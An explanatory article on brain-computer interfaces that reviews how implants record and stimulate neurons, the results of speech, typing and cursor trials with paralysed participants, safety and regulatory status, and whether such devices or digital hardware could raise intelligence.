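# Brain-computer interfaces, the speed of digital hardware, and whether either makes a mind more intelligent

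## What brain-computer interfaces are and why they are linked to intelligence

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands or text for a machine, or delivers signals to the brain. Most people who receive implanted BCIs today are paralysed and use them to move a cursor, spell out words or work a robotic limb. Some engineers and futurists suggest that a direct link between brain and computer would make a healthy person more intelligent, and some of them expect a mind running entirely on digital hardware to be more intelligent still.

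Specialists disagree about what counts as a brain-computer interface (BCI). *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment from the US Government Accountability Office, generally describes BCIs as technology that lets a person control an external device with brain signals, and adds that some definitions also include devices that stimulate the brain. *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which the user must perform a set mental task or receive a set stimulus, and must get the result back while using the system. This excludes a monitor that reports in the morning on how well its wearer slept. An implant that predicts an epileptic seizure and interrupts it is an unsettled case, since the patient does nothing to operate it. The wider definition suits a discussion of intelligence,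 because a brain joined to a computer would have to receive signals as well as send them.

### From spikes to commands

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than in the fluid around it. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. When it rises past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, positively charged sodium rushes in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a thousandth of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the neuron's output fibre and triggers the release of chemicals at the far end, which raise or lower the voltage of the next neurons. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so the information lies largely in which neurons fire, how often and when.

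When a neuron spikes, the current changes the voltage in the fluid nearby, and an electrode, a small metal contact, measures the change. Within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron, the electrode can detect single spikes. Further away, it cannot distinguish them and instead records a field potential, the summed activity of thousands or millions of cells.

Decoding means working out from such recordings what the person is trying to do. Schalk (2008), in *Brain–computer symbiosis*, describes a regularity in the motor cortex, the strip of brain surface that directs the muscles. A neuron there fires fastest when the limb moves in that neuron's preferred direction and slowest when it moves the opposite way, and in between its rate follows a cosine curve:

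rate = b + k cos(θ − p)

Here θ is the direction of movement, p is the neuron's preferred direction, and b and k are constants for that neuron. One neuron's firing rate is not enough to identify the direction, because a movement 40 degrees to the left of p produces the same rate as one 40 degrees to the right. A second neuron with a different preferred direction usually resolves the ambiguity, and averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. Researchers fit the constants by recording the neurons while the person attempts known movements. They then use the fitted equation to estimate the intended direction from new firing rates.

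A BCI has to be calibrated against a known action, so Schalk points out that calibration is impossible for mental faculties that correspond to no measurable action. A BCI can predict, with some error, only the intentions that its designers built into the task, and Chen and colleagues warn against the popular belief that it can read any intention. This matters for the hope that BCIs could raise intelligence, because abstract reasoning is much harder to pair with a measurable action than a hand movement is.

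### Where the electrodes sit

Sensors closer to the neurons generally record more detail and take more surgery to place.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and requires no surgery. The skull and scalp weaken the signal and spread it sideways, as *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* explains, and the system must be set up again every day. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives the resolution of EEG as about 10 millimetres and 50 milliseconds. A patch of cortex that size holds millions of neurons, so EEG detects broad shifts in activity but not the firing of single neurons.

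Electrocorticography (ECoG) places electrodes on the brain's surface, above or below the dura, the tough membrane that encloses the brain. Schalk puts its resolution at tenths of a millimetre, compared with centimetres for EEG, and its frequency range at 0 to 500 hertz, compared with 0 to 50. The surgeon has to go through the skull but leaves the cortex intact. In 2008, Schalk thought ECoG offered the best trade-off between signal quality and invasiveness, because one study had decoded the position and velocity of people's hands from surface recordings about as accurately as earlier work in monkeys had done with electrodes inside the cortex.

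Intracortical arrays sit in the brain tissue and can record the spikes of individual neurons. Researchers have used them for cursor control, robotic arms and speech. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025) describe several drawbacks in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*. The surgeon must open both the skull and the dura, which carries a small risk of infection and tissue damage. The materials may also degrade, and decoders that depend on spikes typically need frequent recalibration because the signals drift.

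Endovascular electrodes reach the brain through a blood vessel. The Stentrode, made by the company Synchron, is an expanding metal tube, 8 by 40 millimetres, with 16 electrodes around it, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. A doctor feeds it through the jugular vein in the neck into a large vein beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. Chetty and colleagues, some of whom work at Synchron, followed five people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses, for six to twelve months and found that the signals stayed largely stable. In the live task, the users used these signals to give a single command, the equivalent of a mouse click.

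### Reading and writing, restoring and augmenting

The recordings described so far read signals out of the brain. Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons from outside, usually with small electric currents. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, wondered in the 1940s whether sound could enter the nerves of deaf people without first becoming a mechanical vibration. Hearing implants that send pulses into the auditory nerve were already in widespread use when Schalk wrote. When a decoder misreads a hand movement, the user sees the cursor go astray and can correct it. Writing has an added difficulty, because the stimulator has to set off a pattern of activity that the person experiences as a sound, a touch or, in the most ambitious proposals, a piece of knowledge.

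Restoration means returning an ability that injury or disease has taken away. Cognitive augmentation means raising memory, reasoning or learning above what the person could do when healthy. The field does not always use the words this way. In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved an implant named NEO, which Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, describes as the first invasive motor BCI in the world with approval for routine clinical use. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* calls it a system for "hand motor function augmentation", but NEO is restorative because it lets people with injured spinal cords grasp a cup through an air-driven glove. The American company Neuralink also tests its implant on people with paralysis. Its next and largest step, Silverman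 reported in November 2026 in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, is a trial for which people with ALS may be eligible. According to GAO, the risks of brain surgery limit implant trials to people with severe disabilities.

Chen and colleagues mention three uses for healthy people: holding attention for longer, selecting items by thought while the hand steers a joystick, and controlling a third, robotic arm. Only the gain in attention comes close to cognitive augmentation, since the other two give the user another way to act. Schalk noted that in people who can move their hands, a system that responds to imagined hand movements may also respond to real ones, because the two produce similar signals.

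### Terms for information and speed

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails in a coin toss. An information rate is the number of bits transmitted per second. Someone who calls out the result of a new coin toss every two seconds transmits half a bit per second, however many words they use.

Serial steps must run in order because each depends on the one before, as when laundry must be washed before it is dried. Parallel steps can run at the same time, as when ten machines each wash a separate load. Latency is the time one result takes, and throughput is the number of results per unit of time. If each machine takes an hour per load, ten machines have a throughput of ten loads an hour, but the latency is still one hour. People who call computers fast often don't say whether they mean low latency or high throughput.

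Information rates have a ceiling. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Schalk applied this to brain interfaces. With signal and noise equally strong, a scalp channel of 50 hertz could carry up to 50 bits per second and a surface channel of 500 hertz up to 500. If the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, the scalp channel's ceiling drops to about 0.7. The BCIs of 2008 reached at most 25 bits a minute, or roughly 0.4 per second, so noise alone could explain a rate that low. Cleaner signals from more sites should raise it, and Schalk expected them to. The formula describes the channel, however, and leaves open how quickly a person can form choices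 to send through it.

### The argument for more intelligent minds

The case for linking these devices to intelligence comes down to three claims:

1. An implant can join a brain to a computer.
2. Computers are far faster than neurons and hold more.
3. So the joined mind, or a digital mind, would be more intelligent.

The physiology behind the claim about implants dates back to 1875, when Richard Caton recorded electrical activity from the brains of animals, according to the medical review *Brain–Computer Interfaces*. Hans Berger found in 1924 that electrodes on the human scalp could also detect this activity. Between 1969 and 1971, Eberhard Fetz and his collaborators showed that monkeys could learn to move the needle of a meter with a single neuron to earn food. Vidal (1973), in *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication*, gave the field its name. His system used the brain's response to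 visual stimuli to determine where the user was looking and therefore which way to move a cursor. *Brain computer interfaces for communication and control* (2011) calls this an interesting proof of principle that was far from practical, since it ran on a shared computer with limited capacity and depended on eye movements. The system showed that a brain and a computer could be connected, but it did not improve anyone's thinking.

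The idea that connecting brains to computers would improve thinking came from computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960), an American psychologist who became one of computing's early planners, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would think as no human brain had ever thought. He reasoned that people have many channels active in parallel but are slow and noisy, while the computers of his day were fast and accurate but did only one or a few operations at a time. He also had modest data from logging his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, and that once he had a graph he could find the answer in seconds.

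He admitted that this was a sample of one. He listed shared computer time, better memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment as prerequisites for his remedy, which involved no surgery. He also treated the computer's speed as an obstacle, because a large machine was too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought. It would have to divide its time among many people.

Schalk returned to this argument half a century later. He wrote that search engines and digital libraries had by then removed most of the clerical work, and that the bottleneck was now slow communication between person and machine, which a direct link to the brain could speed up. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had already popularized a bolder version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), forecasting that microscopic devices in the brain's blood vessels would extend human thought with machine intelligence.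 Elon Musk, who co-founded the company Neuralink in 2016, argued that people would need a much faster connection to computers to keep pace with artificial intelligence.

The argument can fail for implants and still hold for digital minds. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote the book *Superintelligence* while at Oxford, takes roughly that position. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, mentions the suggestion that implants could give perfect recall and fast arithmetic, but reports that Bostrom doubts they would lead to superintelligence. He argues that implants carry substantial health risks, that they would struggle to move information better than the senses and muscles do, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also thinks downloading thoughts from one brain into another is infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. He is far more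 confident about machines. He wrote in The Conversation that the ultimate limits of information processing in hardware far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much anyone enhances it. Licklider had similarly conceded in 1960 that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Clinical trials and stimulation experiments can show what an implant carries into and out of the brain, and measurements of human information rates can show how much room for improvement there is. Physics and engineering establish how neurons compare with chips. None of this directly tests the inference in the last claim. A calculator lets a person do sums faster but may not make them better at choosing which sum to do. To test the inference, researchers have to give AI systems more time or memory and see what improves, or study whether people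 who think faster or remember more also reason better.

Whether a brain-computer interface makes someone more intelligent depends on what intelligence means. A workable definition is success across many unfamiliar tasks. It applies to both people and machines, and it excludes a calculator, which does long division better than any person but can do little else. By this standard, an implant that doubled someone's typing speed would not make them more intelligent unless they also began to solve more unfamiliar problems. Researchers disagree about the definition. Some psychologists treat intelligence as one common factor behind scores on many mental tests, while others treat it as a set of separate abilities. Some AI researchers object to counting successes and would rather measure how little experience a system needs before it succeeds.

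## Clinical trials of implants that read brain signals

The evidence that an implant can connect a brain to a computer comes mostly from trials with a few dozen people who have paralysis. Participants try to speak, type or point, a decoder turns each attempt into output on a screen, and researchers measure how much of the output is correct. The trials aim to restore lost abilities, but they are also relevant to augmentation because they measure how quickly and accurately an implant can convey a person's intentions without relying on their muscles.

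### How a speech decoder works

Speech implants read commands for moving the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, rather than ideas. The motor cortex still produces these commands when a person tries to talk, even after disease has disconnected it from those muscles.

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first speech decoder used at home for a long period without researchers present. The user, whom the researchers call T15, is a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech.

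The system samples the voltage on each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software filters out the slow waves and counts a spike each time the voltage on an electrode dips below minus 4.5 times its usual size (its root mean square). It also measures the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur. Every 20 milliseconds, it summarises both measures for each electrode and sends the resulting 512 numbers to the decoder.

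A neural network, a program that learns from examples, turns these numbers into phonemes, the sounds that make up words. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of 41 outputs: the 39 phonemes of American English, silence, and a blank that means no new sound has started. A later step merges repeats and then deletes the blanks, so k, k, blank, a, t, t becomes k, a, t. This lets the researchers train the network on whole sentences without marking when each sound began, which would be hard to mark in the speech of a man whom strangers cannot understand.

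Phonemes alone do not settle the words. "Two" and "too" sound the same, and the network tends to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. The choice falls to a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text how probable each sequence of words is. In outline, a decoder of this kind gives each candidate sentence W the score

score(W) = log A(W) + α log L(W)

Here A(W) is the probability that the neural network assigns to the phonemes of W, L(W) is the probability that the language model assigns to W as English, and α is a weight the researchers tune. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" have the same A, but "two tickets" has a higher L. In T15's system, a simple model based on short runs of words finds candidate sentences using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, and a large language model then rescores them.

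While T15 is talking, words appear with a lag of about 0.2 seconds. When he stops, the software reprocesses the whole sentence, which takes a median of 1.8 seconds with the newest decoder. The language models take about 1.6 of those seconds to choose the words, so reading the brain signals accounts for very little of the wait.

### How much the language model contributes

The word error rate is the number of words that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the intended sentence, divided by the number of words intended. The phoneme error rate is the same measure applied to sounds. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, call the phoneme error rate "raw" because it measures the decoding before any language model processes it. Comparing the two rates gives an idea of how much the language model corrects.

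In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) report phoneme and word error rates for one woman, T12. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the neural network got 19.7 per cent of her phonemes wrong. If these errors were random and a typical word had four phonemes, about 58 per cent of words would contain a mistake (1 − 0.803⁴). The system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong, so on this rough estimate the language model corrected more than half of the words that contained mistakes.

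The team also ran the same brain recordings through a better language model. The phoneme error rate stayed at 19.7 per cent, but the word error rate fell to 17.4 per cent, a reduction of more than a quarter. Restricting the vocabulary helped even more. When T12 chose from only 50 words, the network made slightly more phoneme errors (21.4 per cent), but only 9.1 per cent of words were wrong because there were few words to confuse with one another.

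More recent decoders also rely on a language model. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) tests a decoder without one on Brain-to-Text '25, a shared benchmark of neural recordings, and reports that the best version got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 14.3 per cent, against 17.4 for a comparison model. Its word error rate was higher than the 5.77 per cent achieved by another system that used language models more heavily.

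The language model relies on patterns in what people usually say in English, and its only information about what this person means to say now comes from the phonemes. It therefore helps most with predictable sentences and least with names and odd remarks. T15 has to spell out some proper nouns letter by letter because they are not in the vocabulary. The system's errors can also read as fluent English. T15 marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener could not tell which words were wrong.

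### Speech trials from 2021 to 2026

In the first of these trials, a man who had lost his speech after a stroke communicated with a vocabulary of 50 words. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, he reached a median of 15.2 words a minute, and about a quarter of the words were wrong.

Two teams published much faster results in the same issue of *Nature* in 2023. Willett and colleagues' participant T12 averaged 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary, more than three times the previous BCI record of 18 words a minute, set with imagined handwriting. The other team, which placed its electrodes on the surface of the brain, reached 78 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Both systems got roughly one word in four wrong and needed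 around 17 hours of training data, which took at least 13 days to collect.

T15 faced much less of that burden, according to the first results, which Card and colleagues reported in 2024. After 30 minutes of training data, the decoder got 0.44 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, with 1.4 more hours of data and the full 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 9.8 per cent. It later settled at about 2.5 per cent, at a speed of 31.6 words a minute. T15 had twice as many electrodes in the speech area as T12, which probably helped, but the two people differ in many other ways, so nobody can isolate the effect of the extra electrodes.

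In those months a researcher had to connect the equipment. From the 281st day after surgery, T15's carers could do it themselves in about 20 minutes, and his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Card and colleagues followed him until day 678, by which time he had logged 3,801 hours of personal use and produced 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant he had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and 6.8 by speaking to people who had learned to understand him. He used the system to talk with his family and to keep a full-time job.

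The hours include time when the system was on but he was not using it. At 56 words a minute, 1.96 million words take about 580 hours to say. The paper's abstract describes all of the hours as without researchers, but its daily averages suggest that roughly 300 of them came from the earlier, supervised period. Neither point weakens the result much, since he chose the implant over his other devices on 364 of the 397 days after his carers took over.

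The headline accuracy of 99.2 per cent of words correct comes from a test in which T15 repeated sentences from a screen. He got above 99 per cent when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. He later preferred to mouth the words silently because it tired him less, and he reached about 50 words a minute that way, with 96.5 per cent accuracy. No test combined the speed of 56 words a minute with the accuracy of 99.2 per cent.

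In daily life nobody else knew for certain what he had meant to say, so he rated each sentence himself. He marked 53.3 per cent as fully correct straight away, corrected another 12.9 per cent on screen, and called 26.1 per cent mostly correct, meaning that about two thirds or more of the words were right. The remaining sentences, about 8 per cent, were incorrect. He marked strictly, and he often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. Even so, nearly half of all sentences were slightly or badly wrong at the first attempt, which a healthy speaker would not accept.

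Other teams have tried to shorten the delay and to produce sound instead of text. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a decoder that uses surface electrodes and begins speaking about a second after it detects an attempt to speak. It reached 47.5 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary, and 90.9 when the user was limited to 50 fixed phrases. The test sentences for the larger vocabulary had appeared in the training data an average of about seven times each, so the 47.5 figure does not show how well the decoder would work on new sentences.

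Mouthing words still takes effort, so Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether people with implants could imagine saying them instead. The activity in the motor cortex resembled that of attempted speech but was weaker. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the decoder got about 74 per cent of words right for the best participant. It could also pick up words participants were not trying to send, such as numbers when they silently counted shapes, so the team added a password that the user had to imagine before decoding began. Inner speech is closer to private thought than mouthing is, but the person still has to put the thought into words, and the decoder has to recover them sound by sound.

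### Typing with attempted finger movements

Some people would rather type than speak, and typing keeps a conversation private. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typing system built for two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Each had six arrays of 64 electrodes in the motor cortex.

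The participant looks at a picture of a QWERTY keyboard and tries to move a finger. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), each key corresponds to one finger and one of three movements: up, down or curled. Ten fingers give 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet and a few other keys. Every 20 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which key the participant means. A language model that works on sequences of five characters then corrects the sentence.

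One participant reached 110 characters a minute, or 22 words, with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. The other reached 47 characters a minute, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). These are top speeds, not averages over months of use. As few as 30 practice sentences were enough to set up the decoder, but every session of sentence typing in the team's published data includes a block of at least 20 calibration sentences, whereas T15 could often start talking without any.

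The result improves on earlier systems that relied on hand movements. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, gives 39 correct characters a minute for typing with a cursor and 90 for imagined handwriting. The handwriting decoder got 94 per cent of characters right by itself and more than 99 per cent with autocorrection, which again used knowledge of the language to remove most of the errors.

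### Moving a cursor

T15, whose first name is Casey, writes in Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that he needed a mouse as well as speech decoding to work independently. His electrodes are in the speech area of his brain, but the researchers found that they could also decode imagined hand movements from it. This let him control a cursor, which he used for about two hours a day.

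Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares. The computer marks one square as the target, the user moves the cursor to it and selects it, and then another target appears. The score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

where N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, I the number of incorrect ones and t the time in seconds. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard on which one key deletes. That leaves N − 1 keys for the message, and each wrong selection costs a correct one, because the user would have to spend it on deleting the mistake.

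A 30-by-30 grid has 900 squares, so each correct selection counts as log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 9.8 × 48 / 60, or about 7.8 bits per second. On a 6-by-6 grid, a correct selection counts as 5.1 bits.

T15 scored 2.90 bits per second with the implant on a 14 by 14 grid, or one net correct selection every 2.6 seconds. He scored 0.80 with an eye tracker on the same grid. The eye tracker did better on the 6 by 6 grid, which has larger squares, scoring 2.59 to the implant's 1.67. Card and colleagues found that in practice he used both, selecting the large buttons in the decoder's own menus by gaze and controlling his personal computer with the neural cursor.

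Neuralink reports much higher figures, 8 to 10 bits per second, and gives the same range for able-bodied people using a mouse. On a 30 by 30 grid, that means a correct selection every 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. These are the company's own numbers, so they deserve less weight than a peer-reviewed result with a published protocol. They are also hard to compare with T15's score, because it changed considerably with grid size.

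The score measures how well the user can move the cursor to a target that the computer has already chosen. So even if the numbers are correct, a rate of 10 bits per second in this task does not mean that the person makes 10 bits' worth of decisions each second.

### Safety, lost signals and regulatory status

T15's operation took five hours. Surgeons cut a 5-by-5-centimetre opening in his skull and pushed the arrays 1.5 millimetres into the cortex. He went home three days later. Card and colleagues reported no serious adverse events related to the study in the first eight months. Wires passing through his skin connected the implant to computers that filled a wheeled cart, so he could not use the system away from home.

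After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes. The pattern of activity during speech also stayed similar from month to month on three of the four arrays, and the fourth had never responded much to speech. The decoder compensated for slow drift by retraining itself in the background on the sentences that T15 confirmed as correct. Simpler implants have lasted longer. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review, describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one at home for about seven years without major technical failures. That implant detected clicks, and communicating by clicks is much slower than by speech.

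Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 soft threads, each thinner than a hair, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex. It sends signals wirelessly, so no wire passes through the skin. Noland Arbaugh received the first one in January 2024. Within weeks, some of the threads pulled back from his brain, leaving fewer usable electrodes (unwire.hk, *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦*, 2026). The company changed how it processed the remaining signals and said that his performance then improved, which suggests that software can make up for some lost electrodes.

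More than 30 people in the United States, Canada and Britain have since received the implant in early feasibility studies. Some of them have reached up to 40 words a minute, according to press reports. MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026) repeats this figure from earlier accounts of the tests. That speed, if correct, is below T15's average in daily use.

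On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the country. A pivotal trial collects the evidence on safety and effectiveness that a company needs to apply to sell a device, whereas a feasibility study tests whether the device can work at all. LINK will take adults with severe paralysis from ALS who have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands. Each should expect to take part for about 24 months. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) notes that the company has not said how many people it will enrol.

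The FDA's decision permits only a trial. To sell the implant, Neuralink must still apply for premarket approval, the agency's route for the riskiest devices. That review could take 12 to 18 months, according to a US government commission's estimate cited by unwire.hk. Each patient also takes part in the trial for 24 months, so a sale in the United States before 2029 looks unlikely unless the company can apply on interim results.

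China is further along, since its regulator has already approved NEO for routine use. The glove that NEO controls closes the user's own fingers. The FDA has cleared Precision Neuroscience's film of 1,024 surface electrodes for up to 30 days of use. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience* describes the film's purpose as mapping the brain during medical procedures. A patient could not take it home as a permanent interface.

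### What one or two participants can establish

A single participant can prove that something is possible. Before T15, nobody knew whether arrays inside the cortex could support independent use at home for more than a year, and his case showed that they can. He also served as his own comparison. He communicated at 6 words a minute with a head mouse and 56 with the implant, a difference far too large to explain by chance or enthusiasm.

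One patient's results do little to predict the next patient's. Jude and colleagues' two participants had similar implants and the same software, but one typed more than twice as fast as the other. Their average speed would tell us almost nothing about a third person's. Volunteers for experimental brain surgery may also be unusually motivated, and T15 had a research team that fixed bugs and added features at his request.

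Small trials provide their weakest evidence on safety. If a complication strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that all n patients avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a trial reports no such complication, the largest plausible p can be taken as the value that would produce that result only 5 per cent of the time. With two patients that value is 78 per cent, so a clean record rules out very little. With 30 patients it is still nearly 10 per cent. A healthy person considering an implant would want much stronger assurance, since they would undergo the same surgery with no lost ability to regain.

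The BrainGate2 trial, which enrolled both T15 and the two typists, is meant to gather preliminary safety information and show that the approach is feasible, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a study of one of the typists. A pivotal trial such as LINK should provide more evidence of how often an implant works and how often it causes harm.

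### How the results compare with healthy abilities

Healthy people talk at about 160 words a minute in conversation. Estimates of smartphone typing speed range from 115 to about 180 characters a minute, or 36 words at the usual five characters per word. According to Nature Asia's press release, the faster typist reached 81 per cent of an able-bodied smartphone user's speed, but this would be 61 per cent if the smartphone user typed 36 words a minute.

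| Task | With an implant | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 56 words a minute (Card and colleagues) | About 160 words a minute |
| Repeating or reading sentences aloud | 0.8% of words wrong, at about 31 words a minute (Card and colleagues) | 1–2% of words wrong |
| Typing | 110 characters a minute at best (Jude and colleagues) | 115–180 characters a minute on a smartphone |
| Cursor, peer-reviewed | 2.9 bits per second (Card and colleagues) | 8–10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Neuralink |
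| Cursor, company figure | 8–10 bits per second (Neuralink) | The same |

None of these trials has shown an ability above the healthy level. The only row where a participant appears to exceed it is accuracy in reading aloud, where T15's decoder got fewer words wrong than healthy readers do. The two figures measure different things, because healthy readers' errors are slips of the tongue at full speed, while T15 spoke at about a fifth of conversational pace and a language model corrected the output before anyone scored it.

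The speech decoders of 2023, at 62 and 78 words a minute, were also faster than smartphone typing, but a healthy person can dictate to a phone at twice the decoders' speed without surgery. Cursor control comes closest to matching what healthy people can do. If Neuralink's figures are right, its users point about as well as people with a mouse. That would be a remarkable restoration of a lost ability, but it would give a healthy mouse user no reason to switch.

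The trials provide even less evidence about intelligence, because they measured communication and control, not whether anyone reasoned or remembered better with the implant. The 2024 report on T15 does include one cognitive measure, a short screening test for mental impairment. He scored 27, the highest mark the modified test allowed, and kept that score for the eight months of the study. This is reassuring about harm, but the test could not have detected an improvement because he already had full marks.

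## Experiments that send signals into the brain

The implants in the speech and cursor trials carry signals out of the brain. For a computer to help someone think, its results also have to reach the brain, and a person with working eyes can already read them off a screen. Researchers have used electric currents in the human brain to make people see spots of light and feel touch, and to improve their memory for words and pictures. They have also tested in animals whether a brain can learn to use signals it has never received.

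### Why writing is harder than reading

Current spreads out from the tip of an electrode and excites the cells around it. Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma (1968), in *Excitation of pyramidal tract cells by intracortical microstimulation*, measured this in the motor cortex of cats. The current needed to make a neuron fire rose with the square of its distance from the tip:

I = I₀ + k r²

Here r is the distance, I₀ is the current that fires a neuron right beside the tip, and k averaged about 1,300 microamps per square millimetre. By this formula, the 150 microamps used in some of the memory experiments below would reach neurons up to about a third of a millimetre away. In human cortex, a sphere of that radius contains several thousand neurons.

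*Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons* (Histed, Bonin and Reid, 2009) reports that, among individual cells observed in animals, weak currents from an electrode activated only a scattered minority, some of them far from the tip. This happens because the current also excites nerve fibres that pass near the tip. Experimenters can therefore choose where the current goes but not exactly which cells respond.

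A decoder can work without that control. Pollsters can estimate the result of an election from a thousand voters because those voters resemble the rest, but changing those thousand votes would rarely change the result. T15's speech decoder likewise recovers words from 256 electrodes in a region with millions of neurons. Writing a word into the same region would presumably require driving a much larger share of those neurons into the right pattern of activity.

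Experimenters also have to know which pattern to send. For vision and touch they have a rough guide, because the brain lays out the visual field and the skin as maps on its surface. Nobody has a comparable map for the concept of a mortgage or a step in a proof. The neurons involved in a memory are scattered, and the pattern differs between people. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) had to derive patterns for categories such as "animal" and "tool" separately for each patient.

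*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, however, reports that patterns recorded in some rats improved memory when researchers played them into the brains of other rats. But all of the rats were doing the same simple task, so the patterns may have conveyed little beyond the few choices it offered, which are far simpler than people's ideas of a mortgage.

Brent Roeder told Physics World that most interfaces rely on the brain to learn what the device's signals mean, while his team tries to match the signals the brain already uses. Sensory implants combine both approaches, since they follow the brain's known maps and rely on learning for the rest. Memory implants depend mainly on matching.

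### Artificial vision

When current enters the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, the person sees a spot of light called a phosphene. *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex* (Brindley and Lewin, 1968) reports on a blind woman who was given an implant with 80 electrodes. Many of the electrodes produced phosphenes, mostly at fixed places in her visual field. This suggested that an implant could build a picture from phosphenes as a screen does from pixels.

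Phosphenes do not combine as neatly as pixels. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision in sighted and blind humans*, found that stimulating several electrodes at once tended to produce a formless blob. Stimulating them one after another, in the order a pen would draw a letter, worked better. Similarly, a letter traced on someone's palm is much easier to recognise than one pressed into the skin all at once. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute this way, but the shapes came from a small set, so this does not mean they could read at that speed.

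*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández and colleagues, 2021) describes a woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes inserted into her visual cortex rather than laid on its surface. Over six months she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of objects. *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that monkeys with 1,024 electrodes could tell apart simple shapes and letters.

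Adding electrodes to a visual implant may not sharpen vision in proportion. In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects of human visual cortical stimulation* (2024), Fine and Boynton of the University of Washington simulated what a patient with 45,000 electrodes would see. A film of a cat that is clear at 45,000 pixels came out blurred and barely recognisable. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges and patches of various sizes, and neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so stimulating them together produces a smear instead of the dot a screen would show. The result comes from a model, and a real patient might do better after practice.

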